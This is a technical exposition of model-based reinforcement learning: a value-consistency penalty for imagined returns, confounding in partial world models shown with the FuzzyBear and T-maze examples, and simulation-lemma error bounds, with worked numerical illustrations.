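A 15-step simulation trains $\pi$ and $V$ once, at its first state, and $\pi_h$ and $V_h$ 14 times. The real agent never acts with $\pi_h$, which only has to choose sensible actions after the simulation's first step. Rezende and colleagues tie the two values together but describe no loss that pulls $\pi_h$ towards $\pi$.

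### Why the last value has no target

A three-step simulation contains four values, at $s_0$, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, but only three returns. Training the fourth value would require a reward from a fourth step, which the simulation doesn't include. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same mismatch in its code for Dreamer's lambda-returns, where a function takes T + 1 values and produces T targets, using the last value only to start the backward calculation.

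The last value also receives no gradient through the targets it helps to form. *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of update on real experience and marks the bootstrap value with a minus sign to show that no gradient passes through it.

When an agent learns from real play, this gap closes without any extra step, because after each update the agent continues from the state where it stopped. That state comes first in the next batch and gets its own return. A simulation isn't continued this way. The next one starts from another recorded agent state, where the program trains V, not $V_h$.

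Dreamer also excludes the last state of each rollout from its main critic loss, but this does less harm because the same critic is also trained at the starting states. $V_h$ is trained only at $h_1$ to $h_{T-1}$, which excludes the starting state, so its output at $h_T$ is an extrapolation from those states.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) considers a related case of extrapolation, in which a faulty model predicts states that the agent can never reach. Real experience never corrects the values of these states, so the values depend on the network's initial weights and on how it generalises. Planning then spreads these values to real states. In the algorithm of Rezende and colleagues, the value at the end of a rollout can be arbitrary even when the model predicts a reachable situation, because no return trains $V_h$ at that depth.

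### The squared penalty

While the model retraces a recorded trajectory, the program has both $h_t$ and $s_t$ for every time step. Rezende and colleagues use these pairs to train $V_h(h_T)$ to be close to $V(s_T)$ with an L2 penalty, meaning a squared difference. They do not write out a formula. One that fits their description is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(V_h(h_t, z_t) - \mathrm{sg}(V(s_t))\right)^2$$

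Here β weights the penalty against the other losses, and the stop-gradient sg keeps V fixed as the target. The appendix specifies neither β nor the stop-gradient, although its wording implies that $V_h$ should be adjusted to match V. The sum runs over all steps because Rezende and colleagues applied the penalty at every step. Penalising only the last step would also give the bootstrap value a target, and they had not tested which choice works better.

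For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a three-step simulation predicts rewards of 0, 0 and 1. $V_h$ gives the last simulation state a value of 4. On recorded trajectories that lead to the same simulation state, V gives the agent state a value of 2. The target for $V(s_0)$ with each of these values at the end is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{with } V_h = 4: &\quad 0 + 0 + 0.81 \times 1 + 0.729 \times 4 = 3.726 \\
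\text{with } V = 2: &\quad 0 + 0 + 0.81 \times 1 + 0.729 \times 2 = 2.268
\end{aligned}
$$

The penalty for this pair is $(4-2)^2 = 4$. If $V(s_0)$ is currently 3, the first target is 0.726 above this baseline, so the update makes the first action more likely, whereas the second target is 0.732 below it and would make the same action less likely.

The derivative of the penalty with respect to $V_h$ is $2 \times (4-2) = 4$. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, one update lowers $V_h$ from 4 to 3.8, and the target for $V(s_0)$ falls to about 3.58. Repeated updates bring the target down to 2.268 if V stays at 2.

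Without the stop-gradient, the same update would also raise V from 2 to 2.2, even if 2 was correct. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar danger in a different loss, which trains a model and a value function to agree with each other. If gradients pass through both sides of the comparison, training can settle on a model that predicts zero reward and a value function that predicts zero value everywhere.

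The penalty compares only values, so the states can differ. This seems sensible, because h cannot contain what the agent has not yet observed, and much of what s contains is irrelevant to reward. Other losses that align values use the same idea. In *VPFlow* (2026), a model trained this way had lower value errors over 16-step rollouts than a model trained to match states, even though its predicted states were further from the real ones.

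### What the penalty converges to

Rezende and colleagues ran one experiment with the algorithm, comparing models with and without z, and did not vary the penalty. The results below on what the penalty can and cannot do therefore come from short calculations using the formulas above and invented numbers, and are not their findings.

Many different agent states can go with the same simulation state, since the real observations differ from one trajectory to the next. For a given $h_T$ and $z_T$, and with V held constant, the average penalty splits into two parts:

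$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V_h - V(s_T))^2\right] = \left(V_h - \mathbb{E}[V(s_T)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[V(s_T)]$$

All the averages are over recorded trajectories with that $h_T$ and $z_T$. Only the first part depends on $V_h$, and it is zero when $V_h$ equals the average of $V(s_T)$, so that average minimises the penalty.

The size of the penalty alone is a poor measure of how well the two value functions agree. In the earlier example of the robot and the battery charger, V is 10 or 2 with equal probability, so the minimiser is 6. The penalty is then 16 in either case, since both 10 and 2 are 4 away from 6. If $V_h$ were 7 instead, the average penalty would be 17. A penalty of 16 therefore means a perfect fit here, but in a predictable building it would mean an error of 4.

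Policy training also needs this average at the end of a return. A penalty on the absolute difference would lead to the median instead. If a charger were behind only one door in ten, the average value would be 2.8 and the median 2, so a robot using the median would undervalue opening doors.

The variable z can reduce the remaining penalty. Suppose z is the intended action, and the behaviour policy intends to enter a room only when it has seen a charger there. Then z identifies which room it is, so $V_h$ can learn 10 for one intention and 2 for the other, and the penalty falls to zero. The average over simulations is still 6 because the model samples each intention half the time.

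Leaving out the stop-gradient would be especially harmful in such random environments. The penalty would pull the 10 down and the 2 up, because it is zero when V gives both rooms a 6. The real agent could then no longer tell from its value function which room is better.

### The last step or every step

With n-step returns and a fixed horizon, only the value at the last step enters the targets. The values of $V_h$ at earlier steps serve only as baselines, so their errors add noise to the policy update but no bias. This suggests that the penalty is essential only at the last step. Applying it at earlier steps would mainly give the shared network more training examples. If the agent uses lambda-returns or varies the horizon, the earlier values also enter the targets, so penalising them matters more.

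The penalty may also have a drawback. At earlier steps $V_h$ has two targets, the simulated return and the real-state value, which can differ even if the model is perfect. Suppose the robot's values of 10 and 2 arise because entering a room with a charger is worth 10, entering one without is worth −2, and turning back is worth 2. An agent that sees the room enters only when there is a charger, and averages 6. But if the behaviour policy chose its actions at random, z contains no information about the room, and $\pi_h$ has to make the same choice every time. Its best option is always to enter, which averages 4.

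The simulated returns therefore pull $V_h$ towards 4, and the penalty pulls it towards 6. With equal weights it would settle at 5. The correct value for the real agent is 6, because it will look before it decides. So a simulation that stops at the door and uses the penalised value gives a better estimate than one that goes on with $\pi_h$. This benefit of the penalty does not depend on drift in the model. It arises because the real-state value reflects the extra observations the agent will have made by then.

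It also suggests that penalizing every step may weaken the penalty's effect. One network computes $V_h$ at all depths, and if it cannot distinguish the last step well from the earlier ones, their compromise value of 5 will also affect the last value. The two versions would be easy to compare in an experiment.

### Agreement without correctness

The penalty makes $V_h$ only as accurate as $V$ on average. If the true value were 5 in the example with values of 4 and 2, the penalty would lower $V_h$ from 4 to 2. The penalty itself would fall from 4 to 0, but the error in $V_h$ would grow from 1 to 3.

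A close fit to a learned target can be misleading. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), which tested a policy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the critic learned either from the final reward or from a bootstrapped target that contained its own estimates. With the bootstrapped target, the critic soon accounted for nearly all the variation in its target, but the policy's training remained unstable, and the good fit did not mean that the critic predicted the observed returns accurately. Training on the final reward was more stable, but an imagined rollout that stops after 15 steps usually doesn't include a final reward.

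Cutting a rollout earlier does not avoid the problem either. In *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta and Lee (2026) let a Dreamer-type agent choose where in a rollout to stop relying on the model and use the critic's value instead. They point out that this makes the agent rely on the critic rather than the model, without removing the errors in either.

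### How a reward error feeds back

In the algorithm of Rezende and colleagues, V learns from simulated returns that end in $V_h$, and the penalty trains $V_h$ on V. An error in the model's rewards can therefore pass between the two many times, making V less accurate.

Suppose the discounted rewards in every simulation of n steps add up to δ too much. Write e for the resulting error in V, and assume that the penalty has done its work, so that $V_h$ has the same error. The target for V is then wrong by δ from the rewards and by $\gamma^n e$ from the bootstrap value. Training stops changing V when

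$$e = \delta + \gamma^n e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma^n}$$

With γ = 0.99 and n = 15, $\gamma^n$ is about 0.86 and the final error is about 7.1δ. If V and $V_h$ start out correct, the error is δ after the first round of training, 1.86δ after the second and 2.6δ after the third, and it reaches half its final size after about five rounds.

Longer simulations reduce this factor, from about 20 for 5 steps to 2.5 for 50. This reduces the error in V if δ stays the same, for example if the model always overrates the first reward because g starts the simulation badly. But if the model overrates every reward by 0.01, a longer simulation also contains more of these errors, and V ends up too high by $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$ whatever the horizon. The loop makes V the value that the policy would have if the model's rewards were real.

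Errors mislead the policy when they differ between states, because an error that is the same in every state cancels when the update subtracts the baseline. For example, suppose a robot can choose between two corridors and stay in either indefinitely. The model overrates each 15-step simulation by 0.1 in the left corridor and is accurate in the right one, which is really better by 0.5. An error of 0.1 would not change the decision, but feedback increases it to about 0.71, so the robot turns left.

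The penalty is not the only cause of this, since Dreamer's single critic has the same loop. Without the penalty, V would inherit whatever error $V_h$ had at the last step. That error might be smaller than 7.1δ or far larger, and training would do little to reduce it.

Real rewards can weaken the loop. Farquhar and colleagues also combine their agreement loss with training on real data, and warn that "self-consistency is *not* all you need". If half of V's training targets are real n-step returns with the usual bootstrap value at the end, the reward error enters only half as often, and the factor falls from 7.1 to about 3.6. If that half is complete real returns with no bootstrap value, the factor falls to about 0.9, because those targets contain none of the critic's error. However, complete returns measure how well the behaviour policy did, which may be much worse than what the new policy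 would achieve from the same state.

Some recent agents first train the critic on real data. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), the critic first learns from real n-step returns while the policy and the model stay fixed. The critic of *DexWAC* (2026), a system for robot hands, also learns from recorded transitions before imagined ones, and a slowly changing copy of it supplies the value at the end of each imagined return. By the calculation above, an accurate start and a slowly changing copy both delay the growth of the error, but neither lowers its final size if all later training is imagined. This is because each round multiplies any initial error by 0.86 and adds the reward errors again.

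### States the recorded data do not cover

The penalty requires pairs of $h$ and $s$ for the same moment, which only recorded trajectories contain. A simulation under the new policy has no $s_T$ because its actions were never carried out in the real world. The penalty therefore trains $V_h$ on action sequences that the behaviour policy chose, but the new policy relies on $V_h$ at the end of its own sequences.

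The overlap between the recorded action sequences and those the new policy would choose can shrink quickly with the horizon. If the behaviour policy picks the new policy's action with probability 0.9 at each step, about 21% of the recorded 15-step sequences match what the new policy would do. If the probability is 0.5, the share is about one in 33,000. $V_h$ can generalise from similar sequences, but the penalty can't be used to check its accuracy on sequences that were never recorded. Training the policy to maximise returns will also tend to steer it towards sequences whose final value is overestimated.

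The penalty does not require a good behaviour policy, because the target $V(s_T)$ is the value of following the new policy from that state on, whichever policy brought the agent there. This value changes as the new policy improves, so the penalty has to stay active throughout training. If the program trained $V_h$ once and then froze it, later simulations would end with the value of an outdated policy.

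Rezende and colleagues require the behaviour policy to explore enough that every action has a chance of appearing in the data after every z. This guarantees coverage only as the amount of data grows without limit. They also list their model among those that need repeated training as the policy changes. Each time the agent acts with its improved policy and stores the results, it adds pairs for the penalty from states that this policy really reaches. If the simulated value was too high at one of these states, the penalty now compares it with V at the real state. Later simulations start from that real state and correct its V, as far as the model's rewards allow.

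## Small problems with known answers: models misled by their own training data

The value-consistency penalty fits the simulated value to averages over recorded trajectories. Those averages can mislead the agent even if its value function is exactly right, because the recorded actions may depend on observations that the model lacks. Rezende and colleagues demonstrate this on a two-decision problem small enough to solve by hand.

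### Bears in the forest

In the FuzzyBear problem, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. It sees which bear it is, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running gives 0. An agent that always hugs earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. The best policy is to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, which earns 0.5 on average. A variant, AvoidFuzzyBear, adds the option of staying at home for a reward of 0.6, which is more than the best policy in the forest earns on average.

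Suppose the agent learns a model that predicts the reward from the starting state $s_0$ and the two actions, $a_0$ (visit the forest) and $a_1$ (hug or run). This is a partial model: it predicts the future without generating or conditioning on all the observations that the policy uses. It leaves out $s_1$, the state in which the agent sees the bear. That saves a lot of work if $s_1$ is a camera image, but from recorded experience the model learns

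$$p(r_2\mid s_0,a_0,a_1)=\sum_{s_1}\frac{p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'}p(s_1'\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1')}\;p(r_2\mid s_1,a_1)$$

The fraction is the probability of each bear given that the agent chose $a_1$. It depends on π, here the behaviour policy. To plan, the agent needs to know what happens if it hugs whichever bear it meets:

$$p(r_2\mid s_0,\mathrm{do}(a_0),\mathrm{do}(a_1))=\sum_{s_1}p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,p(r_2\mid s_1,a_1)$$

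The do-notation comes from causal inference and marks an action chosen independently of the bear. Statisticians call the first formula observational and the second interventional, and the two differ only in how much weight each bear gets.

In one experiment, Rezende and colleagues used data from an agent that visited the forest half the time and, once there, acted optimally with probability 0.9. It hugged 90% of the teddy bears and 10% of the grizzlies, so 90% of the recorded hugs went to teddy bears. A model that ignores the type of bear predicts a reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for visiting the forest and hugging. This is more than the 0.6 for staying home, so an agent that plans with this model goes to the forest. There it will earn an average of 0.25 if it hugs every bear, and at most 0.5 if it checks the type of bear first.

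This is confounding because the bear influences both the action and the reward. The association between hugging and reward therefore overstates the effect of hugging. More data of the same kind would not help, because 0.85 is the correct average for the recorded hugs. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of partially observed environments that produce identical recorded data but respond differently when someone else chooses the actions.

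Even behaviour that is not very good can cause the mistake. If the agent acts optimally with probability p, the predicted reward for hugging is p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5, which is above 0.6 when p is above about 0.73.

### A variable between seeing and acting

The remedy is to record a variable that lies on the path from the agent state to the action. In the algorithm of Rezende and colleagues, this variable is z. The agent chooses its action from z alone, so the bear can influence the action only through z. Such a variable is a backdoor because conditioning on it blocks the indirect route between the action and the reward through the bear.

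Take z to be the intended action. Among all the visits on which the agent intended to hug, only an occasional random replacement made it run instead, so comparing the two outcomes within this group is like running a small randomised trial. Averaging over the groups gives the interventional prediction:

$$p(r_2\mid s_0,\mathrm{do}(a_0),\mathrm{do}(a_1))=\sum_{z_1}p(z_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,p(r_2\mid s_0,a_0,z_1,a_1)$$

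For the data above, suppose that the 10% of wrong choices are already in the intention and that random replacements are rare. The model then learns these average rewards:

| Intended action | Probability | Reward for hugging | Reward for running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0 |

Hugging regardless of z gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, which is correct. But the simulated policy may also use z, and its best choice is to hug only when z is "hug". That gives the forest a value of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425, so staying at home wins. (If the wrong choices came from the random replacements instead, z would identify the bear and the forest would be worth 0.5, which is still less than 0.6.)

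The value of 0.425 is correct for a policy that knows only z, but an agent that looks at the bear could achieve 0.5. *Causally Correct Partial Models*, a set of online reading notes on the paper, points out that the model cannot evaluate an agent that derives z from its state differently, because the distribution $m(z\mid s)$ stays fixed. If staying at home gave a reward of 0.45, the agent would wrongly stay there. Rezende and colleagues propose also improving the policy in the forest and then retraining the model on the new behaviour, which works only if the agent keeps visiting the forest.

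They discuss several choices of z:

| Choice of z | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent state | Contains everything the policy used | Hard to predict, and irrelevant details make simulations noisier |
| The policy's action probabilities | Informative if different states lead to different probabilities | The model must learn a distribution over lists of probabilities |
| The intended action | Few possible values, so easy to predict and to search over | Leaves out whatever did not change the intention |
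| A layer of the policy network | Any layer works in principle | The model needs to know how precisely to reproduce it |
| The index of a cluster of similar layer values | The designer sets the number of clusters | Some confounding can remain if the clusters lose information |
| Nothing | Simplest model | Valid only if the behaviour policy ignores the state, and allows only fixed sequences of actions |

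A model can also avoid confounding by generating every observation in full, but this is slow when the observations are images. Dreamer comes close to using the whole agent state because its rollouts generate the latent state its policy acts on, so the model omits little that influenced the recorded actions.

### Exact calculations and trained policies

Rezende and colleagues separated the effect of confounding from ordinary learning errors by generating 500 random behaviour policies for FuzzyBear and calculating exactly what each kind of model would learn from them. The value from the model with z was never lower than what the behaviour policy earned, and the agent could always achieve it in the real environment. The model without z gave increasingly unrealistic values as the behaviour policy improved. For perfect behaviour it predicted 1.0, twice what the best policy can earn.

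The formulas above show the pattern for an agent that acts optimally in the forest with probability p:

| p | Earned by the behaviour policy | Best value without z | Best value with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.175 | 0 | 0.425 |

If the model includes z, data from an agent that is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as data from one that is right 90% of the time, because the simulated policy can do the opposite of what z suggests. If the model leaves out z, the best plan seems to be to run from every bear, because most of the wrong agent's recorded hugs went to grizzlies. Confounding can therefore also make a model too pessimistic.

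Random exploration weakens the bias only slowly. In another exact calculation, Rezende and colleagues added random actions to perfect behaviour. As the share of random actions rose from 0 to 1, the value from the model without z fell from 1.0 to 0.25, while the value with z stayed at 0.5. By the same formula, an agent using the model without z would choose to stay at home in AvoidFuzzyBear only if more than half of the actions were random.

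The policy-gradient experiment used learned networks, the algorithm with the penalty and the data described above. Over 50 runs, the policy trained in the model without z earned less than 0.6 in the real environment, although its predicted reward was more than 0.6. With the intended action as z, the agent earned the optimal 0.6 and predicted its reward correctly. This agrees with the hand calculation and shows that a policy trained on imagined rollouts exploits the confounded prediction.

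### Tree search, and why MuZero copes better

A model can also be used to search through possible futures, for example with expectimax search, which takes the best action at each decision and the average over outcomes at each chance event. On AvoidFuzzyBear, the search needs a depth of three to cover a decision, a chance event and another decision. Rezende and colleagues found that, at that depth, the search consistently chose the forest when it used the model without z, but solved the task when it used the other models they tried.

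MuZero, a DeepMind program that masters board games and Atari by planning with a learned model, should have the same problem because its model steps forward using only actions. Yet it did surprisingly well on AvoidFuzzyBear, and Rezende and colleagues examined its search trees to find out why.

MuZero is protected mainly because its value estimate right after the first action is correct. The agent chose that action at $s_0$, which the model knows, so there is no hidden cause yet. For the data with 90% optimal behaviour, this estimate would be 0.425, the average the agent actually earned in the forest. MuZero averages the values of all positions it examines below a move, so the correct estimate loses influence only after many simulations have gone deeper.

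The search also spends less time on actions to which the learned policy gives low probability. If grizzlies are more common than teddy bears, the agent usually runs, so the search rarely examines the misleading hug. MuZero had fewer problems in that case, but the published test instead used a teddy bear probability of 0.55. Adding explicit chance events to the search also helped, because the extra branches make the search shallower and so more reliant on the correct early value.

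Rezende and colleagues also tested both kinds of search on MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts. All the models learned from the same pretrained policy, so none had an advantage in exploration. In at least eight runs per method, the model without z led to visibly lower scores with both expectimax and MuZero's search. With z, MuZero's search found a much better policy than the pretrained one. The fixed data made the task harder. Expectimax did better when it collected its own data, because the model could then learn from the results of acting on the plans.

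### The T-maze and the return of over-optimism

The most realistic test used a T-shaped 3D maze in which food appears at random on the left or the right. An agent learned to find the food, while a model trained on the agent's experience learned to generate the video frames. Here z was the policy's action probabilities. The model received three real frames, followed by the real agent's actions. The frames did not reveal the food's location, so food should have appeared in about half of the model's rollouts.

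Rezende and colleagues found that when the model sampled z, around 50% of rollouts ended with food. The model without z generated food much too often. A trained agent turns towards the food, so this model had learned that food appears wherever the agent turns. When the researchers gave the model the real agent's z instead of a sampled one, it consistently generated food, which is correct because the real z depends on what the agent has seen.

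These results come from the period of training after the policy had reached its best performance but before it stopped exploring. Later, as the policy became nearly deterministic, the model with z also generated too much food and became about as over-optimistic as the model without it. According to Rezende and colleagues, the agent can avoid this by continuing to take some random actions.

Once the agent always turns the way z indicates, a network that links food to the turn fits the data as well as one that links food to z. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that hidden causes and missing actions are separate obstacles to predicting the effects of a new policy, so removing one does not remove the other. Missing actions can also have the opposite effect, and *AnyGoal* (2026) describes models whose predictions do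 not depend on the action they receive and instead follow what would have happened under the behaviour policy.

Some combinations are rare even with exploration. The tree-search experiments used random actions only 1% of the time, so even if z is a perfect backdoor, a long rollout under a very different policy depends on the network's predictions for combinations that rarely appear in its training data.

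### The same error in later work

Later researchers have taken up this diagnosis more than the method. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes partial models among the uses of backdoor adjustment. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020), a related theoretical work from the same year as the FuzzyBear paper, applies the adjustment directly to the equation that links the value of one state to that of the next. This corrects the values themselves if the data include enough information about the hidden cause.

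*Shaking the foundations* (2021) identifies the error in sequence models, such as language models, that act by predicting their own next action. Such an agent can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task, as if hugging a bear were evidence that it is a teddy bear. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a confounded prediction in one module of an agent can spread to other connected modules.

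The error does not require a world model. Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, study critics that learn the value of a whole sequence of actions from recorded data. The agent that produced the data saw the states in between and reacted to them, but the critic does not see them. They measure the mismatch by ε, a bound on how far the recorded states and actions differ from those that would result from replaying the same actions blindly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and sequences of h actions, the value of imitating the recorded sequences can be wrong by up to

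$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^h\right)}$$

They construct examples that reach this bound. For γ = 0.99, h = 5 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 51, and no value can exceed 100. So in the worst case, a 5% mismatch produces an error of about half the range of possible values.

Part of their remedy is to carry out only the beginning of a sequence and then choose again. In AvoidFuzzyBear this would help only after the first mistake. The agent would still leave home for a predicted 0.85, but once it saw the bear it could earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.25. Removing the confounding would not be enough for critics of action sequences either, because the correct value of always hugging is lower than the value of a policy that reacts to the bear. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) finds that, for this reason, such critics can settle on inaccurate values in random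 environments.

Rezende and colleagues could record z because they controlled the agent. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) considers demonstrations by an expert who knows something the learner can never observe. In one task, a short corridor runs beside lava, and the expert walks through it only when the wind is favourable. Walking forward almost always succeeds in the demonstrations, but the learner cannot observe the wind.

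Their model takes as input both the action to evaluate and the action the expert chose. If the two agree, it predicts the recorded outcome. If they differ, no recorded outcome exists, so training pushes the prediction towards states that a non-expert reached, such as the lava, while limiting how abruptly predictions can change. The expert's action plays much the same role as z, but for pessimism instead of exploration. In FuzzyBear, for example, the most pessimistic assumption is that every hug the expert avoided would have given a reward of −0.5. If 90% of the behaviour is optimal, always hugging then gets a value of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.175, which is below the true 0.25.

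Huang and colleagues trained a critic on rollouts from this model. The resulting agent reached the goal in 92% of attempts in the windy corridor, against less than 60% for every method that ignored the confounding. In a maze with hidden swamps, it succeeded every time by taking a detour. The standard version of their method took the shortcut and succeeded in 35% of attempts, close to the 34% chance that all three swamp cells on the way were inactive. The smaller advantage in a maze with falling rocks, 82% against 63%, is harder to interpret because the new model also learned from forced crossings that exposed the collisions, while the standard method did not.

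Robot models trained on expert demonstrations show similar optimism. In *VLAW* (2026), adding the robot's own successes and failures to the training data largely removed this optimism. *MiraBench* (2026), which includes human judgements of 906 generated videos, documents models that show success where the robot's actions should fail. Confounding may contribute to this, but so may the lack of failures in the data.

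### What a two-decision problem can show about the penalty

A small change to FuzzyBear, used here as an illustration and not a published result, shows how confounding affects the penalty. Suppose the reward arrives one step after the hug and the simulation stops just before it. The agent has seen the bear, so its value function V correctly values the state after a hug at 1 for a teddy bear and −0.5 for a grizzly. Without z, the simulation state contains only the visit and the hug, and 90% of the recorded trajectories that lead to it involve a teddy bear. The penalty therefore pulls the simulated value $V_h$ to 0.85, but the correct value for always hugging is 0.25.

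V is exactly right here, and the penalty is at its minimum. With z, $V_h$ learns 0.85 after an intended hug and −0.35 after an unintended one, which average to the correct 0.25 over simulations. The remaining penalty is 0.2025 in both models, so its size can't be used to detect the confounding. The penalty can make the simulated value match the recorded data, but removing the confounding in those data requires conditioning on z or on the full observations.

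Stopping the simulation one step earlier avoids the problem, as stopping at the door did for the robot looking for a charger. If the simulation ends in the forest, before the second action, it contains no action that depended on an unseen bear. Once the policy has learned to hug only teddy bears, the penalty trains $V_h$ to the forest's true value of 0.5, even without z. MuZero avoids the problem in the same way if its value after one step is accurate.

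AvoidFuzzyBear is a poor test of the penalty. The episode ends after the second decision, so a simulation that runs to the end needs no bootstrap value. A shorter simulation stops one step from a real state, so it has little room to drift. Since Rezende and colleagues did not vary the penalty, the success of their causal model is evidence for z and not for the penalty.

A longer version of the problem could provide that evidence. For example, the reward could arrive 30 steps after the hug while simulations stop after five. The correct values would still be easy to calculate, but every simulation would depend on the value at its end. Training the same causal model with and without the penalty would show how much the penalty contributes.

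## What theory says about errors in imagined returns

In a problem as small as AvoidFuzzyBear, we can calculate exactly how far an imagined return is from the real one. For larger problems, theorists instead prove bounds on the error of the whole return, given a limit on the model's error at each step. The actual error can be far smaller than the bound.

### The simulation lemma

The best-known bound is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it and then improve it. The lemma compares the value of one policy in the real environment, $V^\pi$, with its value in the model, $\hat V^\pi$. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Write $\varepsilon_R$ for the largest error in a predicted reward, and $\varepsilon_P$ for the largest share of probability that the model puts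 on the wrong next states. For example, if a robot's wheels really slip 5% of the time and the model never lets them slip, $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.05. Then for every state

$$\left|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first term is the discounted sum of a reward error of $\varepsilon_R$ at every step. The second has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a wrong next state can eliminate all the reward that would have followed, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

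With γ = 0.9, $\varepsilon_P$ = 0.05 and perfect rewards, the bound is 4.5, and no value can exceed 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 495, which gives no information because no value can exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr traced this to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It lets the model misplace another 5% of the total probability at every step, which comes to 100% after 20 steps and 200% after 40. In fact the model can only misplace probability that is still in the right place. At least 95% of that remains after each step, so at least $0.95^{15}$, or 46%, remains after 15 steps. Their bound uses this fact:

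$$\left|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P)}$$

In the two examples, the bound gives 3.1 instead of 4.5, and 83 instead of 495. Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches this bound, so no better one is possible without further assumptions. In their case, the agent in reality stays in a state with a reward of 1 at every step, but in the model it has a probability $\varepsilon_P$ per step of falling into a state with no reward. A 5% error per step can therefore remove most of the value when γ is 0.99.

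An agent that trains in the model also chooses its policy there, which doubles the possible loss. If the model underestimates the best policy's return by 3.1 and overestimates another's by 3.1, the agent could choose the second policy even though its real return is 6.2 lower.

### Separating reward errors from dynamics errors

The simulation lemma doesn't account for how far off a wrong prediction is. If a robot always lands at one point and the model predicts a point a millimetre away, the model puts all the probability in the wrong place, so $\varepsilon_P$ is 1. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance instead. It defines $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ as the largest distance between the predicted and the real next state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ as the largest error of the learned reward function.

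A small distance is harmless only if nearby states lead to similar outcomes. Lipschitz constants express this: a function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For the dynamics f, the reward r and the policy π, the conditions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\|f(s,a)-f(s',a')\| &\le L_f\left(\|s-s'\|+\|a-a'\|\right)\\
|r(s,a)-r(s',a')| &\le L_r\left(\|s-s'\|+\|a-a'\|\right)\\
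\|\pi(s)-\pi(s')\| &\le L_\pi\|s-s'\|
\end{aligned}
$$

Write κ for $L_f(1+L_\pi)$. If γκ is below 1, the real return J and the imagined return $\hat J$ of a policy satisfy

$$\left|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}+\frac{\gamma\,(1+L_\pi)\,L_r}{1-\gamma\kappa}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right]$$

If γ = 0.9, $L_f$ = 0.5, $L_r$ = 1 and $L_\pi$ = 1, then κ is 1. The coefficient of the reward error is 1/0.1 = 10, and the coefficient of the dynamics error is 10 × 1.8/0.1 = 180.

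The factor of 180 comes from errors that accumulate. When the imagined state differs from the real one, the policy also chooses a different action, and together these differences can produce a gap at the next step of up to κ times the current one. Here κ is 1, so the existing gap can persist in full while each step adds up to another $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. After t steps the gap is at most $t\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$, and the reward is off by at most twice that, because the state and the action both differ. Discounting and adding up $2t$ over all steps gives 180. Dynamics error is a distance between states and reward error is an amount of reward, so this doesn't mean that dynamics errors matter 18 times as much as reward errors.

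The result is very sensitive to the constants. The coefficient falls to about 64 with $L_f$ = 0.4 and rises to 1,800 with $L_f$ = 0.55. Above about 0.556, the formula gives no bound. Timor and colleagues conclude that a model should represent states in a way that keeps these constants low, though they note that such a representation might make the next state harder to predict.

The condition can fail even when errors shrink toward zero. Suppose a robot at position s moves to s + a, and its policy is a = −s/2. Any gap between two positions halves at each step. But with $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.5$, the formula's upper bound on the gap grows by half at each step because it doesn't account for the action counteracting the gap.

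Timor and colleagues compared the bound with the actual difference in return on 525 test configurations, of which 150 were synthetic problems and 375 were linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, a standard family in control theory. The bound held every time, as a proven inequality should when its conditions are met, but it was usually loose. The median ratio of the bound to the actual difference was about 65 overall, 29 on the control problems and 286 on the synthetic ones. In the tightest cases, the difference reached more than 99.9% of the bound. The bound therefore works better as a worst-case limit than as an estimate of the typical error.

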